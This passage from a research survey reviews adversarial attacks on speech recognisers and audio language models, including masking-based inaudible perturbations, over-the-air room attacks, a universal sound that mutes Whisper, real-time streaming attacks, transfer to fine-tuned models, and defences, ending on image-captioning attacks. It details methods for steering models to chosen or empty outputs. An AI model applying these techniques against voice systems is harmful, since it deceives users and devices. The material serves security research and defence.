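More recent white-box results are consistent with the main finding. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) used projected gradient descent to alter 1,000 LibriSpeech utterances, changing each sample by at most 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. This raised Whisper base's word error rate from 5.25% to 76.78%, while random noise within the same limit raised it only to 5.51%.

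The same attack raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0, a CTC-based recogniser, only from 3.94% to 17.38%. The attack maximised the CTC loss, which Cisse and colleagues had already found to be a weak surrogate for untargeted attacks, so this result may not mean that wav2vec 2.0 is more robust.

Attackers can also ignore the transcript and push the model's internal representation of the speech away from its original value. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) did this to several audio encoders at once, including Whisper's, and raised Whisper's WER from 2.1% to 111%. With Gaussian noise at a similar level, the WER was 2.2%. However, their perturbation had an SNR of about 16 dB, which is much louder than in Olivier and Raj's tests.

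*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) reports the best recent figures for chosen sentences. It used the same target sentence as Olivier and Raj and also gave the first token extra weight. The attack puts a computed sound of about a second before the speech, which makes the decoder write the target and then an end-of-transcript token, so the real speech never appears in the transcript. The transcript matched the target exactly for 83.91% of LibriSpeech test recordings with Whisper large-v3, 95.95% with the faster large-v3-turbo and about 92% with two Meta OmniASR models with language-model decoders.

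These rates are not comparable with the 2018 and 2022 results because the attacks add a separate sound before the speech instead of faintly changing the speech itself. The rates also don't cover CTC recognisers, which Liu and colleagues tested only on adding a phrase before the true transcript. The original test used a quiet perturbation, computed for one recording, to produce an exact target sentence. None of these 2026 papers repeats that test on a newer recogniser. The evidence that current systems are vulnerable to untargeted white-box attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence on quiet targeted ones.

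### Defences and their cost

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input before the model sees it. For a classifier, it comes with a guarantee. If class A wins with probability $p_A$ over the random noise, and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the majority answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A transcript is not a class, so *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) turns the problem into a yes-or-no question, whether the WER stays within a chosen threshold, and certifies the answer.

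The guaranteed radius is tiny for audio. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is about 0.026. In a ten-second clip with 160,000 samples and a typical speech amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation 35 dB below the speech has an L2 norm of about 0.36, roughly 14 times the radius. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) also points out that the guarantee applies only to the representation that receives the noise, so smoothing a model's internal features does not directly certify robustness to changes in the waveform.

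Smoothing can still help in practice beyond that radius. In a brief test by Olivier and Raj on Whisper base, noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ cut the WER under attack from 90.3% to 35.6% at 35 dB, and from 80.4% to 21.4% at 40 dB. It also raised the WER on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, so users would get nearly three times as many errors even when no one attacks. Stronger noise ($\sigma = 0.03$) was worse in every respect, with a WER of 18.9% on clean speech and 37.6% under the 35 dB attack.

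Adversarial training seems to have much smaller drawbacks. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested four variants of it on Whisper-small, along with several ways of cleaning the input. One was a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies and which *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) had suggested as a defence against attacks that suppress part of a transcript. Another, AudioPure, cleans the audio with a diffusion model, a type of generative model. The table gives WER on LibriSpeech. VMI-FGSM is a gradient attack designed to transfer between models.

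| Defence | Clean speech | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 61.06% | 78.84% | 75.43% |
| Adversarial training (four variants) | 5.70–5.86% | 8.13–9.80% | 30.29–39.14% | 67.23–71.26% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.45% | 16.28% | 42.04% | 68.39% |
| AudioPure | 6.17% | 8.38% | 42.38% | 70.86% |

Liao and colleagues introduced the feature attack, which converts the speech into the features of a separate speech model, changes those features by up to 10% of their overall size, and turns the result back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates audio. The conversion alone causes few errors (a WER of 6.6% without the attack loss). Adversarial training had prepared the model for small changes to the waveform, but this attack can make larger ones.

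Liao and colleagues computed all these attacks on the undefended Whisper-small and then tested the resulting audio on the defended versions. The PGD figures of 8% to 10% therefore don't show that adversarial training withstands a white-box attacker, who would use the defended model's own gradients. The feature attack's high figures are more informative because that attack succeeded without those gradients.

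A defence by Zhang and colleagues calls for similar caution, because they computed the attack used to test it on other encoders, not on the model they were defending. They retrained a speech tokeniser, the component that converts audio into units for a language model, on 2,000 utterances altered by their own attack. On a spoken-command task, the retrained tokeniser scored 77.9 under attack, compared with 35.0 for the best existing tokeniser they tested. On clean speech it scored 92.7, compared with 96.7.

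Prescott and colleagues measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Their defence passes the audio through a neural codec, which compresses it into entries from learned codebooks and then rebuilds it. Against a PGD attack that ignored the codec and had a budget of 0.001, the best codec lowered Whisper's WER from 38.46% to 8.94%. Choosing a codebook entry has no useful gradient, so they next tried an attack that computes gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged, a shortcut Carlini and Wagner had used for MP3. WER was only about 7%, even with a budget of 0.005. They then computed the attack using a weighted average of codebook entries instead of a single choice, and tested it on the real codec. WER rose substantially when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed safest against the attack that ignored the codec, but that advantage largely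 disappeared.

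## Can people hear speech attacks, and do they survive a loudspeaker and a room?

Carlini and Wagner made their perturbations quiet and fed the altered files directly into the recogniser. An attacker targeting a phone or voice assistant would usually have to play the sound through a loudspeaker without people nearby noticing. Researchers can hide perturbations in digital files fairly well, and some attacks survive playback in a real room. But attacks played over the air have mostly needed audible noise to make a recogniser write a chosen sentence.

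### Why a small norm does not mean inaudible

An L-infinity budget allows the same maximum change at every sample, so attacks under it tend to add faint noise throughout a recording. Loud vowels cover this noise, so it is easier to hear in the pauses between words. Xie and colleagues note that standard norms are a poor measure of audibility, which is why some audio researchers base their budgets on human hearing instead.

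Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared the two approaches. One attack minimised the L2 norm of the perturbation, and the other minimised the part that was audible according to a model of hearing. On average, the speech had about 190 times the energy of the first attack's perturbation (an SNR of 22.7 dB) but only about five times the energy of the second's (7.1 dB). Even so, 25 listeners rated 36% of the second attack's clips as clean, compared with 14% of the first's.

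### Auditory masking

The second attack relied on auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. MP3 compression uses the same effect to discard sounds that nobody would hear. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking in a targeted attack, described in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

The attack first cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and computes each window's spectrum, which is the strength of each frequency, on a decibel scale where the strongest frequency is at 96 dB.

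Next, it finds the maskers, the frequencies strong enough to hide others. A masker has to be a peak in the spectrum, loud enough for a person to hear in silence, and the strongest frequency within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands based on how the ear separates frequencies. Around 1,000 Hz, one Bark is roughly 150 Hz.

The third step is the masking threshold, the level below which a listener should not notice an added sound. For a masker with level $P$ at position $b$ on the Bark scale, the threshold at a distance of $d$ Barks is

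$$T = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b - s\,d$$

The slope $s$ is 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. For maskers above 40 dB, it is gentler towards higher frequencies, so masking spreads further upwards. For example, a masker of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz, where $b$ is about 8.5, hides sounds up to about 72 dB at its own frequency. The threshold falls to 59 dB one Bark higher, at about 1,165 Hz, and to 45 dB one Bark lower, at about 850 Hz. The attack then adds the thresholds of all the maskers to the threshold in silence to get a single threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency $k$.

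Finally, the attack penalises only the part of the perturbation above that threshold. If $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level on the same decibel scale and $K$ is the number of frequencies, the penalty for one window is

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big)$$

In the example, a 55 dB perturbation adds nothing to the sum at 1,165 Hz but adds about 10 at 850 Hz.

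Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise this penalty from the start, because a large perturbation is difficult to push below the threshold while it also has to fool the recogniser. They therefore split the optimisation into two stages. The first ignores masking and looks for a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, gradually tightening an L-infinity bound as Carlini and Wagner did. The second removes that bound and minimises

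$$\ell_{net}(f(x+\delta),\, y) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta$$

where $\ell_{net}$ is the recogniser's ordinary loss for the target sentence $y$. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the attack is succeeding and falls when it is failing. The perturbation can therefore get louder overall in the second stage, as long as the extra energy stays where the speech covers it.

The attack was tested on Lingvo, a recogniser that generates text one token at a time. All 1,000 altered LibriSpeech recordings produced their target sentences exactly, although the targets were about as long as the original sentences, which made the task easier. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error. It received the recordings as digital files, not through a loudspeaker.

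### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to judge 100 of these recordings. The listeners wore headphones and could replay the recordings as often as they liked. For comparison, the researchers used Carlini and Wagner's method to make a version of each recording with the same target sentence.

| Question | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking |
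|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original as more natural in a pair | – | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The difference between 19% and 23% is not statistically significant. But when people heard the clips side by side, they did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is a little too strong. The single-clip test is closer to a real attack, since a victim would rarely have the original to compare it with.

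Ettenhofer and colleagues got less favourable results with their masking attack on a different recogniser. Their listeners rated 82% of the originals as clean, compared with 36% of the masked clips, and picked out the original in 80% of pairs. Nobody identified any of the target words in the masked clips. The survey was small, its listeners were colleagues and friends, and its web page showed each clip's waveform, which could have revealed some of the changes.

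### Simulated rooms

A room changes sound because the microphone picks up the direct sound and then many echoes. The impulse response $r$ describes the strength and delay of each. The microphone receives the convolution of the played sound with this response,

$$(x * r)(n) = \sum_m x(m)\, r(n-m)$$

which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the recording. Suppose a desk produces a single echo, half as strong as the direct sound, that travels 34 cm further and arrives one millisecond later. At 1,000 Hz the echo arrives in step and raises the amplitude by half, but at 500 Hz it arrives half a cycle late and cuts the amplitude by half. A perturbation that depends on a precise balance between those two frequencies would no longer work.

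The attacker usually doesn't know the impulse response in advance, so Qin and colleagues optimise the average loss over a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of simulated rooms:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\ell_{net}(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the convolution with one room's impulse response. A simulator computes that response from the room's dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Each gradient step uses a new random room. Convolution is differentiable, so the gradient passes back through it to the original audio samples. The method comes from work on images, where it produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle.

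Qin and colleagues computed their attack with 1,000 simulated rooms and tested it on 100 recordings in 100 other simulated rooms. The WER in the table compares the transcript with the target sentence, so a lower value means a more successful attack. For unaltered speech, it compares the transcript with the true sentence.

| Audio in simulated rooms | Exact match | WER | Heard noise |
|---|---|---|---|
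| Unaltered speech | 31.4% | 15.4% | 6% |
| Attack optimised over rooms | 63.0% | 14.5% | 100% |
| The same, with masking | 49.7% | 23.0% | 83% |

Attacks computed without simulated rooms never produced the target sentence in this test, so optimising over rooms clearly helps. But it also made the perturbation obvious, and adding the masking penalty reduced the share of listeners who heard noise only to 83%. A larger perturbation can make the attack more robust, but here a looser amplitude bound raised the exact-match rate only from 63.0% to 64.6%.

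The 49.7% figure may also be too high. Masking could be added to only 81% of the robust examples, because the rest no longer worked in enough of the training rooms once it was added. If the 49.7% covers only that 81%, the rate for all the examples is about 40%. Qin and colleagues say that their examples do not yet fully work over the air.

### Recordings from real rooms

*IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit that combines a neural network with a separate search for the most likely words. Ettenhofer and colleagues attacked a SpeechBrain model, and Protopopov's *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) attacked wav2vec 2.0. All three attacks were white-box and aimed to make the model output a chosen sentence. Liao and colleagues played back their untargeted feature attack, which only tries to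 cause errors. The results below all come from sound that a microphone recorded in a real room.

| Attack | Aim | Equipment | Distance | Best result | Did listeners notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schönherr and colleagues | Chosen sentence | Makes not named | About 3 m; also 1–6 m | 5 of 20 examples | No listening study |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Chosen sentence | Dockin D Fine speaker, Blue Yeti microphone | 0.5, 2 and 3 m | 8.4% success | Yes; they rated 2–6% of robust clips as clean |
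| Protopopov | Chosen sentence | JBL Go 3 speaker, laptop microphone | Not given | 4 of 10 playbacks of one file | No listening study; still sounded like noise |
| Liao and colleagues | Any errors | Loudspeaker, smartphones | Not given | WER of 78.23% | Mostly not, in a separate test |

Schönherr and colleagues optimised adversarial examples over simulated rooms and played each one five times in a laboratory. In a room with a reverberation time (the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB) of 0.42 seconds, five of 20 examples produced the exact target. At 0.65 seconds, two worked when the simulation had included much longer echoes, and none worked otherwise. With masking, the best result was two of 20. In the most robust version without masking, the speech had only about twice the energy of the perturbation in a typical segment, so people would almost certainly notice the perturbation.

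The same approach occasionally worked elsewhere. With a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone, two of 20 examples succeeded in a lecture room and one each in a meeting room and an office. One succeeded with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open. These rates are low, but Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker can compute many examples and keep the best one.

Ettenhofer and colleagues show that simulation can greatly overestimate how well an attack works in a real room. For the target "Please open the door", 86% of simulated playbacks produced the exact sentence, but no playback in a real office did with the loudspeaker only 50 cm from the microphone. Across all four target sentences, the average WER against the target in the office was 94.8% at 50 cm and 99.0% at 3 m.

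They suspect that their simulation left out how loudspeakers and microphones alter sound. Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020), in *Metamorph*, also identified the devices as a main source of distortion. Protopopov therefore added a simple filter for the loudspeaker and microphone, along with small random time shifts and more than 700 simulated rooms. The best file produced its exact target in four of ten playbacks, with a WER of 9%. Without the simulated rooms, the WER was 87%. Without the filter, two in ten playbacks succeeded, but with so few playbacks the difference could be chance.

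Protopopov also reports that masking made the attack more robust, raising successes from zero in ten to four in ten. This is surprising, since masking restricts the perturbation. But the masked version took 11.5 hours to compute and the unmasked version took one, so the longer optimisation may explain the improvement.

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to know the room. When Ettenhofer and colleagues limited the simulation to reverberation times of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, which probably included that of their office, the rate of exact matches rose from zero to 8.4%. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time. Schönherr and colleagues concluded that a general attack works better than one tailored to the room. Their average word error rates support this, but each version produced six exact matches out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong.

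Chen and colleagues report the highest targeted success rate, 90% against DeepSpeech at 6 m with a clear line of sight. They report the same rate at 3 m for a version with better sound quality. Other targeted results are far lower, although the recognisers and test conditions differ too much for a direct comparison. More recent attacks have tried to make the simulation more realistic. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses perturbations to protect speakers' privacy, draws on 615 impulse responses from real environments. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) hides its attack in music and adds other people's speech during the optimisation.

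Untargeted attacks seem to survive playback more easily than targeted ones. Liao and colleagues played 100 utterances from three people through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for the attacked versions, so playback alone does not explain the errors. In a separate listening test, ten volunteers judged 86% of altered clips indistinguishable from the originals. This is the best evidence that an attack can be both hard to hear and effective over the air, but Liao and colleagues call the playback test preliminary. The phones faced the loudspeaker, which was set to a fixed volume, and the test did not compare distances or levels of background noise.

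Commercial assistants are harder targets because the attacker cannot compute their gradients. *ALIF* (2024) tested seven commands on Amazon's Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. Most worked at 15 cm, but at 2 m only one worked on Echo and four on Cortana.

Attackers can also use ultrasound to keep a command inaudible. *DolphinAttack* (2017) shifts an ordinary spoken command above 20 kHz, and the microphone's circuits turn it back into normal speech. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) reports an average success rate of 76% on five assistants, with a range of 8.85 m. In these attacks, the recogniser correctly transcribes a command that people cannot hear. The attacker needs an ultrasound transmitter near the device, whereas an adversarial example could come from an ordinary loudspeaker playing a video.

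## Can speech attacks work on any recording, on live speech or on an unknown system?

Most of the attacks so far were white-box and gave the attacker the whole recording in advance. An attacker without the recording can still make Whisper transcribe nothing almost every time by playing one prepared sound, but must know which Whisper model is in use. Live speech is harder to attack, because the attacker has to act before hearing the words. Against an unknown system, the attacker usually has to compute the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. This rarely makes the system output a sentence the attacker chose, but it can cause a great many errors when the system is a retrained version of a public model.

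### One sound for every recording

Whisper's decoder starts from a few control tokens, which set the language and the task, and then writes text until it produces an end-of-text token. If that token comes first, the transcript is empty. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that triggers the token whatever speech follows. This sound plays before the speech, whereas Olivier and Raj's universal perturbation, which confuses Whisper's language detection, has to play over the speech.

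If $\tilde{x}$ is the sound, $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(J)}$ are the training recordings and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of audio, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log P\big(\text{first token} = \text{end} \mid \tilde{x} \oplus x^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{x}\|_\infty \le 0.02$$

A form of PGD adjusts the sound's 10,240 samples, using a batch of recordings at each step. The 0.02 limit is on a scale from −1 to 1. Only one token has to change, so the attacker doesn't need to control a whole sentence. Computing the sound on one graphics card took about half an hour for the smallest Whisper model and 8.4 hours for the medium one.

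Raina and colleagues computed a separate sound for each of eight models (tiny, base, small and medium, each in an English-only and a multilingual version). They used 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings to compute the sounds and 2,939 others to test them. The sounds silenced 97.8% to 99.7% of the test clips, with the lowest rate on the multilingual medium model and the highest on the English-only tiny model. Random audio in the same place had no effect.

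The clips that the attack did not fully silence were mostly long. For the multilingual medium model, they averaged 43.2 words, compared with 17.2 for the silenced clips. For the multilingual tiny model, the averages were 74.6 and 17.8. The attack still removed much of the text from these longer clips, shortening their transcripts to an average of 25.0 words on the medium model and 11.0 on the tiny one. These results don't show what would happen to a recording of several minutes. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so an attacker might have to repeat the sound in each one.

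The same sounds also worked on speech unlike the audiobooks in LibriSpeech. They made Whisper produce no text for between 92.4% and 100% of clips from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings. The attack was much less consistent when Whisper translated foreign speech into English. The tiny model produced no text for 99.9% of French clips, but the rate was only 10.5% for the medium model on French and 7.9% for the base model on Korean. Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack weakens as the source language gets further from English. Their results support this for the tiny and base models, but the small and medium models gave empty outputs more often for Korean than for French. The test also changed both the language and the task, so it is unclear which change protected the larger models.

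The attack's main weakness is that a sound computed on one model works only on that model. The sounds for the multilingual tiny and medium models silenced 0% of clips on every other multilingual size. Raina and colleagues explain this by comparing how each model represents its vocabulary. A word such as "zoo" has similar neighbours in every model because it has a pronunciation, whereas the end-of-text token has none and its neighbours differ from model to model. Computing one sound on several models at once helped only partly. A sound optimised on three English-only models silenced more than 98% of clips on tiny and base but none on small. A user could defend against the attack by running several different recognisers, which would take proportionally more computation.

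Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is short and weaker than typical speech, but they ran no listening test and expect it to sound like static. They also joined it to the recordings digitally, so its effect when played through a loudspeaker is unknown.

### Attacking words that nobody has spoken yet

Someone who wants to disrupt a live conversation cannot run PGD on it in the usual way. By the time the attacker has recorded two seconds of speech and computed a perturbation for them, those two seconds are over. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, therefore trained a network $g_\theta$ to predict a perturbation for the speech to come:

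$$\delta_{[t+\tau,\; t+\tau+r]} = g_\theta\big(x_{[t-2,\; t]}\big)$$

The network takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs a sound of length $r$ = 0.5 seconds, which the attacker plays after a delay of $\tau$ = 0.5 seconds. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the recogniser's average CTC loss over many recordings. The network's input doesn't include the words that follow, so it learns sounds that disrupt transcription across many likely continuations. After training, each prediction takes only 14 milliseconds.

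The network raised DeepSpeech's WER from 11.3% to 80.2% with a perturbation whose peak was 0.8% of the speech's peak (−42 dB). White noise at the same level raised it only to 12.8%. PGD reached 100.9% with the complete recording but only 20.5% when it was computed on past speech and played over future speech, which confirms that a perturbation quickly loses its effect. The network also raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0, which was not used in training, from 3.8% to 28.0%. Chiquier and colleagues compare the sound to a quiet air conditioner and report that the attack also works in real rooms.

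Xie and colleagues tried to improve on this by predicting the speaker's next words. Their attack, Semantic Gambit, transcribes the first one to four seconds of an utterance. Llama 3 8B, a language model, then continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens, about as many as three seconds of speech contain. If the speaker has said "please turn the", for example, the forecast might be "lights off". A generator network combines the audio so far with the transcript and the forecast, and outputs a perturbation for a three-second window.

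In the main result, the attack used one second of listening and no delay, and raised the word error rate (WER) of wav2vec 2.0 from 2.05% to 35.63% at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB. The perturbation lasts only three seconds, so most words outside it are still transcribed correctly. The median WER was 93.3% for utterances of 6 to 15 words but 27.2% for longer ones.

However, a delay of zero is not achievable, because the whole process takes time. Xie and colleagues measured 564 to 729 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, and the forecast took about 99% of that. They also tested delays of 0.5 and 1 second. The table averages their WER figures over the four listening times. "Audio only" is the same generator without text, and the Neural Voice Camouflage column is their reimplementation of the earlier attack.

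| Delay | Semantic Gambit | Audio only | Neural Voice Camouflage | Universal perturbation | PGD with the complete recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 27.9% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 13.9% | 13.6% |
| 1 s | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 12.8% |

Given the measured times, the one-second row is the realistic one for Semantic Gambit, and there the text adds less than three points. The audio-only version doesn't have to wait for a language model, so it could run with almost no delay apart from the time needed to record and play sound. With almost no delay, it reached 15.6%. A faster language model would help Semantic Gambit, but at the measured speed its practical advantage is small.

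It is also unclear how much the forecast itself contributes. In one test, Xie and colleagues replaced it with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming three seconds, which should help at least as much as a guess. Yet after one second of listening and with no delay, WER was 23.53% with the transcript and 35.63% with the forecast. They conclude that the text is useful even when it doesn't match what the person says, but the difference could also be due to luck in training. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the published confidence intervals cover only the variation between recordings. Some figures also move in the wrong direction. After one second of listening, for instance, the audio-only attack got stronger (from 15.15% to 19.57%) when the delay increased from zero to half a second. The main results also lack a version with the transcript but no forecast, which would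 show what the forecast adds.

### Did guessing really beat hearing?

Semantic Gambit's advantage over PGD doesn't show that forecasting is better than full information, because PGD was a weak baseline here. PGD had the complete recording, the correct transcript and the model's gradients, yet it reached only 17.01% in the headline setting. The generator's perturbation did twice the damage within the same budget and the same three seconds, so PGD could have found it but didn't.

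Xie and colleagues gave PGD 40 steps, each moving a fifth of the budget along the gradient. Chiquier and colleagues used only 10 steps against DeepSpeech and report a WER of 94.5% for PGD on wav2vec 2.0, probably with a quieter perturbation. The gap between the two figures is very large, though they aren't directly comparable because Chiquier and colleagues attacked the whole recording rather than just three seconds. The CTC loss, a weak surrogate for untargeted attacks, may be part of the problem, but it can't be the whole explanation because the generator was trained on the same loss. Starting PGD from the generator's perturbation would be a simple way to strengthen the baseline.

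The comparison with Neural Voice Camouflage has a similar problem. Xie and colleagues describe their result as a threefold improvement on the best earlier streaming attack, but their reimplementation of that attack did worse than a universal perturbation in all 12 settings. In one setting, it raised the word error rate only from 2.02% to 2.16%. A network that takes speech as input could output the universal perturbation every time, so a well-trained one should do at least as well.

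### Attacking an unknown recogniser

An attacker who can send queries to an unknown system may be able to estimate its gradients. The usual method adds a small random change $\sigma u$ to the recording, subtracts the same change from it, and compares the losses:

$$\nabla L \approx \frac{L(x+\sigma u) - L(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\, u$$

The attacker averages this over many random directions $u$. Each direction takes two queries, and a ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, so a good estimate for a single step can require very many queries. The method also needs a score for the target sentence. A service that returns only text gives the attacker much less information, because most small changes to the audio don't alter the text.

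Transfer avoids these queries, but it has rarely worked when the attacker chooses the sentence to be transcribed. Xie and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Abdullah and colleagues that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. One reason is that a targeted attack, unlike an untargeted one, needs the new model to output every word of the target. If each word independently had an 80% chance of transferring, a ten-word sentence would transfer in full only about 11% of the time.

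Researchers have disagreed about what else stops attacks from transferring between recognisers. One view is that recognisers differ too much in architecture, settings and training data. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the fragility of the perturbation may matter more, and that earlier attacks may have fitted DeepSpeech too closely to work elsewhere. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise during optimisation and transferred from a Kaldi model to the commercial recogniser iFlytek. The fragility explanation also fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that faint random noise destroyed their quietest adversarial examples on DeepSpeech.

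Many newer recognisers have more in common because they are trained first on large amounts of unlabelled speech and only then on transcribed speech. In 2023, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj described perturbations that transfer between such models. In tests by Xie and colleagues, perturbations from a generator trained against wav2vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a similar model, from about 2% to 19.05%. Whisper-small, which was trained on transcribed speech and has a different architecture, stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its 4% error rate on clean audio.

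Attacks transfer best when the unknown system was built from a public one. Many organisations train a public recogniser further on their own recordings (fine-tuning) and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects them. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed untargeted perturbations on the original public models, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and applied them to the fine-tuned models without querying those models beforehand.

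The average WER of the 12 fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and even the most resistant one reached 68.4%. The same perturbations produced an average WER of about 136% on the public models themselves, so fine-tuning weakened the attack but left it severe. According to Nafez and colleagues, the vulnerability persists even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. A fine-tuned model starts with all of the public model's parameters, so it probably inherits most of its weaknesses. The different sizes of Whisper share a design but not their parameters, and the muting sounds did not transfer between them at all. However, muting is a stricter test because it requires one exact output.

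Nafez and colleagues also propose a defence. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on attacks against its current version. TransferBreaker instead uses attacks computed on the frozen public model, mixed with others that combine the gradients of both models. It also adds a penalty

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $h_t$ is the private model's internal representation, $h_b$ is the public model's, and $d$ is the number of values compared. The penalty pulls the private model's representation of altered speech towards the public model's representation of the clean original.

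| Training | WER on clean speech | WER under attack from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

An attacker who knows about the defence can partly get around it by fine-tuning a copy of the public model with the same procedure and attacking that copy. Nafez and colleagues tested this on six combinations of model and language, and WER was between 37.2% and 48.9%. The average was about 43%, compared with 24% for attacks made using the public model itself and 16% on clean speech. They did not test an attacker who can also query the private model.

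These results all come from models the researchers ran themselves. There is less evidence on commercial services, and it is older. The tests on Google Voice (published in 2017) and on Amazon's Echo and Microsoft's Cortana (published in 2024) each covered a few clips or commands, and the software has probably changed since.

### Audio language models

An audio language model connects an audio encoder to a large language model, so it can transcribe a recording, answer questions about it or act on a spoken request. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested whether background noise can make such a model mishear its user. They had white-box access to their target, Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder is based on Whisper large-v3.

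Sadasivan and colleagues computed the noise on 100 four-second LibriSpeech clips by pushing the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean speech. At each step they used a random half of the output's values, so that the optimisation could not concentrate on a few of them. They then added the noise to 2,000 clips and compared the transcripts with those the model produced without noise. With a maximum amplitude of 0.1, WER was 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. At 0.01 the difference was much smaller, 28% compared with 21%. The stronger noise peaks at a tenth of the full range, so in many recordings it would be at least as loud as the speech. They report no listening test.

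For a test in a real room, Sadasivan and colleagues played the noise from a laptop along with 25 speech clips and recorded the mixture on a phone. For these recordings they report only perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model was about its own output, and not word error rate. A perplexity of 14 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The average was 14.08 with the computed noise, 2.99 with random noise and about 1 with clean speech. When the model was instructed to ignore background noise, the perplexity under attack fell only to 12. These figures don't show how many words the model got wrong, because a model can be uncertain and still transcribe correctly. The printed examples do include badly garbled transcripts, such as "Peter, look at the front of this dino" for a sentence about Peter crouching in the front seat.

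## Can an image be altered so that a model writes a chosen caption?

An attacker with white-box access can often make a model write a chosen caption for an unrelated photograph. Against closed commercial models, attackers can steer the description towards the content of another picture but have little control over the wording. Studies of these models therefore mostly measure how closely the description resembles the target, often with a language model. This is a weaker test than exact match, and the success rate depends heavily on how much resemblance the test requires.

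### Exact captions, keywords and missing words

A captioning model writes a caption one word at a time, so the probability of the whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. An attacker who wants an exact caption usually minimises the negative logarithm of this product. This is the same summed token loss that Olivier and Raj adapted for Whisper.

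Suppose the target caption has five words and each has a probability of 90%. The whole caption has a probability of $0.9^5$, or about 59%, and a ten-word caption would have about 35%. If the model always picks the most probable word, it still writes the five-word target every time. If it samples words according to their probabilities, it writes something else about 41% of the time.

The hard part is making every word of the chosen caption the model's highest-scoring option. If the target is "a dog on a bed" and "cat" scores slightly higher than "dog", the changes meant to produce "on a bed" may fail, because the attacker computed them with "a dog" as the preceding words.

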